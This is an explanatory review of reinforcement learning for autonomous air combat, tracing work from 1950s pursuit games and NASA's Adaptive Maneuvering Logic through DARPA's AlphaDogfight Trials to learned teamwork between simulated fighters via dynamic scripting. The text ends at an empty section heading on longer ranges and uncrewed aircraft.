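# Learned cooperation in air combat: from one-on-one to many-on-many engagements

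## Air combat and reinforcement learning in brief

Autonomous air combat is the study of computer programs that fly one side of a fight between aircraft. Research dates back to the 1950s and for most of its history dealt with one-on-one (1v1) fights. Many researchers have since moved to many-on-many engagements, in which each side has two or more aircraft (such as 2v2 or 4v4) that must act together. For these they rely mostly on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. Interest has grown quickly. A Google Scholar search reported in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) found 3 titles containing both "air combat" and "reinforcement learning" from 2017, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024.

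### Within and beyond visual range

Pilots distinguish combat within visual range (WVR), where they can see each other, from combat beyond visual range (BVR), where they find each other by radar and other sensors. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) puts the limit of sight on a clear day at roughly 12 km, depending on the size of the other aircraft. According to *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2021), a modern fight usually begins BVR and may end WVR, and the first phase is often the critical one because it determines who enters the next with an advantage.

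A close fight, or dogfight, demands very fast decisions and gives quick feedback. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2022) describes a program built for a contest between simulated F-16s, which was set up by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program moved the control surfaces and throttle 50 times per simulated second, so it could make up to 15,000 decisions in a fight, which lasted at most 300 seconds. For each decision it had the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining "health". Damage began to count as soon as one aircraft had the other in a narrow cone ahead of its nose, so the effect of a good or bad turn could appear within seconds.

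BVR combat is slower, and more of it is hidden. In *BVR Gym*, Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) describe engagements at distances of up to 100 km, where aircraft track each other by radar and pilots avoid violent manoeuvres to save energy. Their program therefore chooses only a heading, an altitude and a throttle setting, and an autopilot flies the aircraft. In Sun and Tan's *BVR Sim* (2026), the program makes a decision every 0.4 seconds. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) hold each decision for about five seconds so that the aircraft commits to a manoeuvre.

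Long-range combat is hard to learn because the result of a shot comes long after the decision to fire. In one of Sun and Tan's test cases, a missile took between 28 and 36 seconds to arrive. At 0.4 seconds per decision, the aircraft that fired it makes another 70 to 90 decisions before the outcome is known, and it cannot take the shot back. Scukins and colleagues note that little happens over long stretches, so the learner gets few signals about what it did well. Dogfights have the same problem to a lesser degree, and Pope and colleagues found the signals there too rare to learn from unaided. Gorton and colleagues suggest that researchers have favoured dogfights partly because their aims are easy to turn into a score, even though real air combat has moved to longer ranges.

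What each side can see differs more in real air combat than in many of the experiments. BVR pilots piece the situation together from radar, warning receivers and data sent by other aircraft. Many simulators provide the opponent's position directly. BVR Gym does too, and omits only a missile's track after launch.

### Flights, wingmen and three forms of cooperation

Military aircraft seldom fight alone. In *The flight lead concept*, Callaghan, a US Air Force squadron commander, gives firepower and mutual support as the two biggest reasons for flying in formation. The basic unit is a pair of aircraft, a lead and a wingman. The lead makes the decisions and is responsible for the mission and for everyone's safe return. According to *Primary Formation*, a text from the US Navy's air training command (CNATRA), the wingman holds the position that the lead signals, keeps the lead in sight and stays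 aware of what is coming. A flight is a group of aircraft under one flight lead. It often has four aircraft in two pairs, which the civilian formation guide of Sport Class (2023) numbers 1 and 2 (the lead and wingman) and 3 and 4 (the second pair). Terms vary, however, and the US Navy calls a pair a section and three or four aircraft a division, while CNATRA keeps "flight" for five or more.

Gorton and colleagues name formations, target coordination and defensive support as the key aspects of cooperation among the members of a flight.

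A formation fixes where each aircraft flies relative to the others, and the spacing has a tactical purpose. In combat spread, an example from the U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* manual, two aircraft fly well apart. A single opponent has to commit to one of them, which leaves the other free to act.

Target coordination means deciding which aircraft deals with which opponent. If two aircraft both go for the nearest enemy, neither is watching the other enemy. Dantas and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in early, informal tests, when they rewarded each simulated aircraft only for its own position. The aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered.

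Defensive support means protecting a teammate who is busy. In the U.S. Navy's manuals, the terms "engaged fighter" and "free fighter" replace "lead" and "wingman" once the pair has sighted an enemy in a high-threat setting. The engaged fighter tries to force the opponent into a predictable path. The free fighter's duties, according to the Navy's *Tactical Formation*, are to keep the engaged fighter in sight, guard the space behind it, coordinate with it for a shot and maintain its own speed and altitude. CNATRA uses the broader term "mutual support" for any arrangement in which each aircraft can add to the other's awareness, give it fire support and clear it of threats.

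Pilots practise all this until it is automatic. Gorton and colleagues note that it is hard to write down as explicit rules for a program. This difficulty is a major reason for letting programs learn it.

### Reinforcement learning, with one example

In a simple example, a blue aircraft has to get behind a red one and keep its nose pointed at red. Red follows a fixed script, while a program that starts with no prior knowledge controls blue. In reinforcement learning, the program is called the agent, and everything outside it, including red, is called the environment.

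The **state** is the full situation at one instant, including where both aircraft are, how fast they are moving and which way they point. The **observation** is the part of the state that the agent receives. If the simulator reveals everything, the two are the same. But if blue has only a forward-looking radar, red disappears from the observation when it moves behind blue, even though it is still in the state. Researchers call this partial observability. In practice, an observation is a list of numbers. The dogfighting agents in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) receive position, velocity, acceleration, distance to opponents and several angles, all rescaled to between −1 and 1.

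An **action** is what the agent does next. Blue, for example, might turn left, turn right or fly straight. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a **reward**, a single number that scores the step. When the next state depends only on the current state and the action, the setup is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for such problems.

In the contest that Pope and colleagues entered, the simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent. An untrained agent that flies at random may never do any damage, and then it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds intermediate rewards so that the agent doesn't have to learn from the final result alone. Pope and colleagues added a penalty that, in its simplest form, equals the angle between the aircraft's nose and the opponent, divided by 180 degrees. In our example, blue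 loses 0.5 at each step when red is 90 degrees off its nose, 0.1 when red is 18 degrees off, and nothing when blue points straight at red. They also penalised flying too low and rewarded closing in from behind.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole fight, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the **discounted return**:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

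Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Pope and colleagues used 0.99 with 50 decisions per second, so a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its weight, and one ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. With a decision every 0.4 seconds, the same $\gamma$ leaves the ten-second reward with 78%. The length of a step therefore also determines how much later rewards count, and an agent that must wait half a minute for the result of a shot would do badly with the settings Pope and colleagues used for dogfights.

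A **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. Often it gives probabilities: in this position, turn left half of the time. The **value function** of a policy is the return that the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen next. The value is high when blue sits behind red and low when red sits behind blue, even if neither has scored yet. That is its use: it gives a verdict on a position long before the fight is over.

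Many of the methods in this field train a policy and a value function at the same time. The **actor** is the policy. The **critic** is a second network that estimates the value function and is used only to train the actor. If blue turns left and the following steps go better than the critic estimated, the difference, called the advantage, is positive, and training makes a left turn more likely in similar positions. If they go worse, the advantage is negative and training makes a left turn less likely.

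### Proximal policy optimization

How much more likely should the left turn become? Simulated fights cost computing time, so one would like to learn from each batch of them several times over. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this with the ordinary method often changes the policy so much that it wrecks what the agent had already learned. Their algorithm, PPO, removes the incentive for large changes. It adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to maximise

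$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

$\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$. The ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

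Suppose the old policy turned left with probability 0.50 and the turn worked out well. Raising the probability to 0.60 improves the score, but raising it further adds nothing. If the turn worked out badly, lowering the probability improves the score only until the probability reaches 0.40. If an update makes a good action less likely, the minimum in the formula keeps the clip from applying. The loss then counts in full, so the optimiser is still pushed to reverse the change.

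Training runs in a loop. Several copies of the current policy fly for a set number of steps, and the algorithm estimates the advantages. It then updates the policy by making several passes over the data with the formula above, and the updated policy flies the next round.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. The negative average is due to one task on which the unclipped version failed badly. PPO has since become a standard baseline, which Pierron and Lahire attribute to its simplicity and reliability. Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained PPO and three other actor-critic methods five times each in a simulated 2v2 BVR engagement, and PPO reached the highest reward. However,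 they left nearly all settings at their defaults, and careful tuning might have changed the ranking.

Two further training techniques come up often. In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. In curriculum learning, an agent trains on easy tasks first and harder ones later. For example, red might fly straight at first and start to turn only once blue can catch it.

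### Why training happens in simulation

A flight-dynamics simulator is a program that calculates how an aircraft moves. It takes the positions of the control surfaces and the throttle, calculates the forces on the airframe, and returns the aircraft's new position, speed and attitude a fraction of a second later. Many experiments in this field use JSBSim, an open-source simulator with a model of the F-16. Sun and Tan run it in steps of at most 0.02 seconds, so it completes at least 20 steps between tactical decisions.

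Learning by trial and error takes many trials. A single training run by Pope and colleagues included tens of thousands of engagements. Flying ten thousand fights of the full five minutes would take each aircraft more than 800 hours, and an untrained policy may well fly into the ground. Recordings of real fights cannot replace these trials, especially for BVR combat. Dantas and colleagues (2021) explain that BVR combat is rarely observable in practice, that flying is expensive and restricted by airspace rules, and that few aircraft are available to stand in for an opponent's. They instead simulated 3,729 scenarios of 12 minutes each, about a month of combat, in some ten days of computation.

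What an agent learns this way carries over to a real aircraft only as far as the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons resemble the real ones. Researchers can simulate the airframe closely with public models, but radar is harder. As Pierron and Lahire note, the performance of military sensors is typically classified, so open research has to approximate the sensors that BVR combat depends on.

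## The duel as the research problem, from 1951 to the first AI dogfights in real aircraft

### Pursuit games

The theory behind computer-flown dogfights started with *Games of Pursuit*, a paper the game theorist Rufus Isaacs wrote in 1951 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* retells one of the paper's problems, in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty parking lot. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more tightly and hopes to hold out until rescue comes.

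A dogfight has the same ingredients: two sides with opposite aims, limits on speed and turning, and moves whose merit depends on the reply. Isaacs treated such contests as differential games, in which both players steer continuously and differential equations describe how the situation changes. Let $V(x)$ be the time until capture from situation $x$ when both sides play as well as possible. The pursuer steers with $u$ to make this time short, and the evader steers with $v$ to make it long. If the situation changes at the rate $f(x,u,v)$, then

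$$\min_u \max_v \left[\,1 + \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,v)\,\right] = 0$$

In words, when both sides play perfectly, the time left until capture falls by exactly one second every second. Solving the equation for $V$ also gives the best steering for both players in every situation.

The difficulty is the number of variables in $x$. In the parking lot, two are enough if the pedestrian can turn on the spot: the pedestrian's distance ahead of the car and distance to the side. Two aircraft need three for their relative position and three more for each one's velocity, without counting altitude and bank angle. Isaacs reworked his RAND reports into the opening chapters of *Differential games* (1965), and others applied the theory to air combat. But according to *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975), differential-game programs still needed too much computation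 by the late 1960s to run in real time under realistic conditions.

### NASA's Adaptive Maneuvering Logic

NASA needed a program that ran in real time because it wanted an opponent for human pilots. Its Langley Research Center was building a simulator with two cockpits, each inside a 40-foot sphere onto which projectors cast an image of the other aircraft. Pilots fly differently from one fight to the next, which makes aircraft designs harder to compare, so Langley wanted an opponent that always followed the same rules. In 1968 it hired Decision Science, a San Diego company, to write the program.

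Burgin and colleagues gave up on programming the named manoeuvres that pilots learn and the situations that call for each, for three reasons. They would have had to rewrite the rules for every new pair of aircraft. The textbooks were too vague to program. For example, one told pilots to start a certain manoeuvre "when it becomes apparent" that they cannot stay inside the opponent's turn. And fighter pilots said they rarely complete a textbook manoeuvre in a real dogfight, because the situation keeps changing.

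Their program, the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML), instead strings together short "elemental" manoeuvres, each with a bank angle, a load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls) and a thrust setting. At every decision it fits a curve through the opponent's recent positions and extends it a little into the future. It then calculates where its own aircraft would be at that moment after each of several trial manoeuvres. For each trial it answers 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent is ahead, whether the opponent can see it, and whether the two are closing at a useful speed. The score of a trial manoeuvre is

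$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{15} w_i q_i$$

where $q_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $w_i$ is the weight of the question. The program flies the manoeuvre with the highest score. The weights were usually all 1, so a manoeuvre with eleven yeses beat one with nine.

This was enough to produce recognisable tactics. When two copies of AML fought each other, a Vietnam-era combat pilot narrating the fight described long "scissors", a weaving contest that nobody had programmed, in which each aircraft tries to make the other fly out in front. Burgin and colleagues report that AML won most engagements against experienced fighter pilots. Hankins (1979), in *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, tested one version with a full aerodynamic model and one with little more than lift, drag and thrust, and found that both competed "extremely well" against highly trained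 pilots.

In today's terms, the 15 questions were a handmade value function. AML looked only one manoeuvre ahead and assumed that the opponent would continue along its present curve. It occasionally chose a manoeuvre that it soon had to reverse, although Burgin and colleagues noticed that this often helped by confusing the human pilot. "Adaptive" in its name meant that the same logic adjusted to whatever aircraft it was flying or facing. AML did not learn. Its questions and weights stayed as people had set them, and nobody had yet tried systematically to find better weights.

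### Approximate dynamic programming

Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman created in the 1950s, offers a way to calculate the values and look further ahead. It rests on an equation that Gorton and colleagues write as

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best possible policy, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $R$ is the reward. The value of a position is the reward for the best next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. One can start with a guess for every state and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. Each repetition carries some of a good position's value back to the positions from which an aircraft can reach it.

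Gorton and colleagues note that the method needs perfect knowledge of $T$ and $R$, and that the computation it requires grows steeply with the number of state variables. Dividing each of the nine numbers that describe the positions and velocities in a duel into ten steps would produce a billion states. Approximate dynamic programming therefore estimates the value function statistically instead of computing it exactly.

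McGrew, Roy and How (2010) applied approximate dynamic programming to the duel in *Air-Combat Strategy Using Approximate Dynamic Programming*. Their program planned far ahead, responded quickly and contained no explicit air combat tactics. It did well in simulation from both offensive and defensive starting positions, and they also flew it on miniature aircraft in an indoor laboratory at MIT. McGrew's thesis, *Real-time maneuvering decisions for autonomous air combat*, adds that the algorithm learned to exploit an opponent's way of manoeuvring, which is useful against that opponent but does not guarantee success against others.

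McGrew and colleagues still had to do much of the work themselves, and they attributed their success to extensive development of features (the quantities from which the program estimates a value), reward shaping and careful sampling of flight paths. They also gave the learning aircraft a slight performance advantage, so the results don't show how well the method would work between evenly matched aircraft. Deep reinforcement learning later reduced the human work, because a neural network can work out many of its own features and an agent that learns from simulated fights doesn't need the probabilities $T$ written down.

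### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known test of learned dogfighting between equals was DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The trials were a low-cost way to find out whether the basic idea worked. They preceded DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which was meant to build pilots' trust in AI. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest, which its staff describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They started in September 2019 and had less than a year.

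In the duels, both sides flew the same simulated F-16, armed only with a gun. The gun did damage within a cone 2 degrees wide, from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose, and damage mounted faster at closer range. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost, and a fight that ran out of time was a draw.

APL supplied practice opponents of increasing skill, from "Zombie", which flew straight and level, to "AlphaMav0", which had learned by self-play. At two events in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought only APL's agents. They first fought each other in May 2020, in a round the organisers added when the pandemic extended the program.

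The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams faced APL's agents again on the first day and each other on the second. The best four advanced to a knockout on the third day. Each match consisted of 20 fights from neutral starting positions. DeMay and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2, and Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final.

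Heron's agent then met an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. He wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick shots as the two aircraft first met. The pilot survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight. He never got to fire a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

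Two agents beat graduates of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. Heron's agent did so in the public match, according to DeMay and colleagues, DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and a report from the same day, Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, write that all four leading teams had the chance to play a best-of-five match against a graduate of the course, and that their agent also won 5–0. Pierron and Lahire's survey credits Lockheed Martin's agent with a 5–0 victory over an Air Force weapons instructor, which can leave the impression that it won the public match. The organisers' account covers only Heron's win, so the evidence for Lockheed Martin's is its own team's report.

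The 5–0 result is good evidence that an agent can learn to win this particular game, but weaker evidence about tactics in a real fight. A computer program had beaten fighter pilots in a NASA simulator more than 40 years earlier. The 2020 agents learned to do it within a year, while working the stick, rudder and throttle of a detailed flight model. But the contest strongly favoured precise aim, and a DARPA commentator quoted by Breaking Defense spoke of the AI's "superhuman aiming ability". DeMay and colleagues list the agents' perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials. A simulated aircraft also loses nothing in a head-on gun attack if it survives with a little health left, whereas Pope and colleagues do not consider such attacks feasible where self-preservation is paramount. Dan Javorsek, who managed the program, warned in remarks reported by Verdict that the AI might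 have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact".

### Inside the runner-up

Pope and colleagues published their design in detail. Their agent, PHANG-MAN, has three low-level policies and a fourth network, the policy selector, that decides which of them flies. Each of the three can fight a whole duel alone. They get the same observations but trained with different rewards and starting positions:

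- The control zone policy tries to settle behind the opponent, in the region where nothing the opponent does can shake it off. Pilots call this region the control zone.
- The aggressive shooter earns reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, including head-on, and earns more for close shots.
- The conservative shooter earns the same for a shot at any distance within range, so it would rather keep a firing position than gamble on a damaging one.

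Fights between shooters tended to end soon after the first hit, sometimes within a single step, which left little to learn from. So the team started these fights with one aircraft in a firing position and gave both aircraft ten times their normal health.

The selector chooses ten times a second, and the chosen policy then makes five control decisions before the next choice. Pope and colleagues trained the low-level policies first and froze them before training the selector. Otherwise, the effect of choosing a policy such as the aggressive shooter would have kept changing while the selector was learning it. The selector's reward stayed close to the contest's scoring, with smaller penalties for pointing away from the opponent or flying too low. Later researchers used a similar division between choosing and flying for whole teams.

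All four networks learned with soft actor-critic, a method that reuses old experience and rewards the agent for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring. The speed of the flight simulation limited training, which took up to a week for a selector and up to a month for a low-level policy on a rented machine with 64 processors and 8 graphics cards.

The selector won at least as often as the best single policy against every opponent, and clearly more often against many of them. Pope and colleagues also compared 13 versions of the whole agent in 300 fights each. Wins minus losses rose from 52 for the first version to 134 for the one they entered. A later version, whose selector earned reward only for shots made and avoided, scored 91. However, two snapshots of the same design after five and six days of training scored 116 and 134, so the smaller differences between versions mean little.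 The three test opponents also came from the team itself. They were the first version of the agent and the two shooters.

The final against Heron exposed a flaw that these tests had missed. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots than its opponent, but from further away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking and often finished the fight with little health left. Pope and colleagues suspect the cause was the tenfold health they had used in training, which made a good position for later worth more than an immediate hit. The simulator provided the opponent's health, but they had not given it to the policies, so the agent had no way to detect when one more shot would end the fight.

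APL's own team, DeMay and colleagues, trained AlphaMav0 with self-play and curriculum learning instead of shaped rewards. They argue that shaped rewards can encourage unintended behaviour and limit what an agent can discover, because the designer has specified part of the solution. PHANG-MAN's habit of breaking off supports their worry, although Pope and colleagues suspect the cause was a change to the training fights rather than a badly written reward.

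### From the simulator to the X-62A

ACE was to go from simulation to small drones and then to full-size jets. An early article, *DARPA Automates Dogfighting To Develop Pilot Trust In AI In Combat* (Warwick), mentions that the program might culminate in two machine-flown aircraft fighting two flown by human pilots.

The dogfight that DARPA and the US Air Force made public in 2024 was still a duel. In September 2023, an AI agent flew the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that software can fly it, against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to.

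DARPA (2026) announced that AI had begun to fly F-16s converted from the regular fleet. It said the X-62A flights had proved that an AI agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight. This claim concerns control of a real aircraft at close quarters. DARPA and the Air Force did not say who won, so the flights provide no real-world counterpart to the 5–0 result of 2020. The flights also did not test cooperation, because the AI had no teammate.

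Even so, getting a learned policy to work outside the machine that trained it was hard. Pope and colleagues had trouble even in simulation, because the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics cards. At 50 decisions a second, these differences added up until some wins turned into losses. The team solved this by truncating the decimals of all the networks' inputs and outputs, but the differences between a real aircraft and its simulation are far larger.

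### Why the duel suited learning

The duel appealed partly because it fitted the way pilots train. Pope and colleagues explain that ACE started with the dogfight because a pilot must master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft. Pilots could also judge a duel. DARPA quotes Javorsek as saying that the goal was "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot".

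The other reasons are technical. DeMay and colleagues point out that a simulated duel runs much faster than real time and that its fixed rules translate easily into rewards. A symmetric duel also suits self-play because it is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers can rank all the versions of an agent with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

Some of this convenience came from simplifying assumptions. Pierron and Lahire note that full knowledge of the opponent's state, which PHANG-MAN had, speeds up learning but is less realistic. They add that many studies use identical aircraft on both sides, which leaves unclear how well the policies would perform in a fight between unequal aircraft.

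The most basic simplification was limiting the fight to two aircraft. An agent in a duel never has to choose a target or look after a partner. Researchers can keep its environment stationary by freezing the policy of its only opponent. The agent also has no teammates, so they don't have to divide credit for a reward among several agents.

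## Why researchers turned from duels to teams

Researchers looked beyond duels for four main reasons. Fighter pilots fly in pairs and fours, real combat has moved beyond visual range, training simulators need believable teammates and opponents, and air forces plan uncrewed aircraft that will fly beside crewed ones. Some of the earliest learned teamwork came from work on training simulators, in which Dutch researchers had two simulated fighters learning to cooperate by 2014, six years before the AlphaDogfight finals.

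### The trouble with scripted opponents

In a training simulator, software flies many of the other aircraft. These "computer-generated forces" have traditionally followed scripts. According to Gorton and colleagues, developers write a script by interviewing experts, turning the answers into a conceptual model and programming the model as a set of rules. The work is slow, and each step can lose some of what the experts know. The scripted aircraft are so predictable that instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand.

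Freeman, Watz and Bennett (2019), in *A testbed for developing & evaluating AI pilots*, blame a shortage of good data. Developers test their agents in a few fixed scenarios, and the agents then fail when a trainee tries something new, even though simulators are meant to let trainees experiment and fail. Freeman and Watz work for Aptima, a US training technology company. Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the 'best of' AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot* adds that good trainees learn to exploit scripted adversaries, while beginners can make mistakes that the scripts don't cover.

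Toubman (2020) remarks in *Calculated Moves* that it is difficult to design the behaviour of one aircraft by hand, let alone two. The members of a pair must also be able to swap roles. If an opponent forces the lead to defend itself, the wingman is better placed to make decisions for both and can attack the pursuer. Reinisch, Ruther and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-Generated Forces Team Behavior within Air Combat Simulations*, describe a growing need for simulated opponents that adapt to the situation.

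### Dynamic scripting

Toubman's solution was to keep the rules but let a program learn which ones to use. The technique, dynamic scripting, came from video games. Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting*, wanted computer-controlled opponents that could adapt to a player during the game. They required the method to be fast, effective, robust and efficient, and its results to be clear, varied, consistent and adjustable in difficulty. It works in a loop:

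1. People write a rule base, a collection of if-then rules such as "if my teammate is alive, fly in formation". Every rule starts with the same weight.
2. The program draws a fixed number of rules at random to form a script. Rules with more weight are more likely to end up in it.
3. The aircraft fights one engagement with this script. When the condition of a rule is met, the aircraft carries out the action. If two rules apply at once, a priority number decides between them.
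4. The program scores the result. Rules that the aircraft used gain weight after a good result and lose weight after a bad one. The other rules absorb the difference, so the total weight stays the same.

On the first draw, the probability of choosing rule $i$ is its share of the total weight:

$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In *Improving Air-to-Air Combat Behavior Through Transparent Machine Learning* (2014), Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues gave each aircraft 31 rules, each with a starting weight of 50, and drew six for each script. Every script also included a few default rules, such as flying towards the opponent's area. A rule's chance of being drawn first is its share of the total weight of 1,550, which is 3.2% at the start. One bad result can lower a rule's weight by at most 25 points. From the starting weight, that halves its chance, but the rule can still be drawn. One rule reached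 an average weight of 178.6, which gives it an 11.5% chance.

Dynamic scripting can only find good combinations of rules that people have already written, so unlike a neural network trained with PPO, it never invents an action. But an instructor can read the finished script and change it.

### Two aircraft that exchange messages

To turn this into teamwork, Toubman and colleagues gave each of two aircraft its own rule base and connected them through messages. They extended the ordinary rules so that each aircraft also tells its teammate what it is doing, for example "evading", and they wrote new rules that respond to such messages. The receiver reacts only if its current script contains a suitable rule. The weights therefore also record which exchanges help the pair to win.

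The pair fought a single opponent that patrolled an area, and a fight counted as a win only if both aircraft survived. To test whether the pair could learn generally useful behaviour, the researchers also had the opponent pick one of several tactics at random and pick again after each defeat. They compared pairs with and without messages over 100 training runs of 250 fights each. After the first 100 fights, the communicating pairs won 63% of the time and the silent pairs 53%. Communicating pairs took an average of 48 fights to reach the point of winning half of their last 20, compared with 84 for silent pairs.

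The two aircraft settled into different roles. The lead came to favour a rule for turning towards an enemy that the wingman was evading. The wingman favoured rules for evasive action when the lead was trying to avoid detection. The lead's habit resembles the free fighter's job of helping a partner under attack. People had written the rule that made this possible, but nobody had assigned the lead that job.

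The messages may not fully explain the improvement, which Toubman and colleagues attribute mainly to the larger number of evasive rules in the communicating pairs' rule bases. Caution helped in this test because losing one aircraft meant losing the fight.

Toubman later repeated the comparison with an updated simulator and revised rules. The silent aircraft received dummy rules that could never be triggered, so that their rule bases were as large as those of the communicating aircraft. In a third arrangement, only the lead learned, and it gave orders to a wingman that followed a fixed script and reported what it saw. Across 90,000 fights in four scenarios, pairs in which only the lead learned won 66.7% of the last 50 fights in each run, compared with 59.6% for the silent pairs and 57.9% for the pairs in which both aircraft learned and sent messages. The last two figures do not differ significantly,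 so the repeat did not reproduce the benefit of communication found in 2014.

Toubman suggests that central control did better because only one rule base was changing. When both aircraft learn, each has to find rules that fit the other's, and the other's keep changing. Central control also leaves fewer combinations to search. With two learners, the lead draws 6 of 26 rules and the wingman 6 of 31. A central lead draws 12 of 39:

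$$\binom{26}{6}\binom{31}{6} \approx 170 \text{ billion}, \qquad \binom{39}{12} \approx 3.9 \text{ billion}$$

However, the smaller search did not make learning measurably faster. The three arrangements did not differ significantly in how many fights a pair needed before it won more often than it lost. Central control also lost its lead to the silent pairs when the opponent held its fire until close range, perhaps because there was little time to coordinate.

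These experiments show that two programs can learn to divide work, but the setting was simple. The aircraft moved only in the horizontal plane, the simulator did not model aerodynamics, and there was no opposing team.

### The Not So Grand Challenge

The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid several companies to build artificial opponents for pilot training and tested these opponents in the same simulated environment. It called the program the Not So Grand Challenge, a joke about its modest means. Gorton and colleagues count nine companies and report that the agents flew in both 1v1 and 2v2 scenarios. Aptima, which led the work, counts eight companies, possibly because it leaves itself out.

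The agents flew more than 70 scenarios, which varied in starting positions, weapons and fuel. The testbed scored the agents on 11 measures, including kills compared with losses, fuel use and time spent within an opponent's reach. Some measures make the most sense for teams, such as how often an agent hit its own side and how well it sorted targets.

After two years, seven agents had gone through the assessment, with results Aptima calls "spotty". Each agent did well in some scenarios and badly in others, and none was the best in all of them. Aptima proposed keeping them all in a library and having an automatic "librarian" pick one for each exercise. The librarian could choose the agent with the best record in that scenario, follow experts' predictions about which agent would teach the most, or use a statistical model that tracks the trainee's progress and selects both the opponent and the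 next scenario. Nextgov's *Inside the Air Force Training Program* (2021) traces a later Air Force contract for AI training opponents partly to this collaboration.

The program is better evidence that there was demand for these agents than that they cooperated well, because Aptima's account doesn't separate the 2v2 results from the 1v1 results. The companies had also designed their agents to win rather than to teach, according to Aptima, and an opponent that always wins may teach a trainee very little.

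### What 25 pilots wanted

Källström, Granlund and Heintz (2022) asked 25 pilots which qualities matter in artificial agents for training. Gorton and colleagues report that the answers depended on the stage of training. For basic training, the pilots considered it essential that agents behave the same way every time. For practising procedures they also wanted agents with advanced tactics, and for full missions, agents that follow military doctrine as well. They considered challenging opponents desirable only in the two later stages.

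The researchers also asked whether trainees should be able to talk to the agents. Communication would be convenient, but teammates often know how to react without it. Speech would be difficult to build, but it is feasible because pilots use fixed phrases on the radio.

These answers support work on artificial teammates, but they suggest a different goal from that of most experiments. An agent rewarded only for winning has no incentive to follow doctrine or be predictable, and a human wingman needs a lead who does both. The study recorded what pilots thought would help them but did not measure what they learned.

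### Longer ranges and uncrewed aircraft

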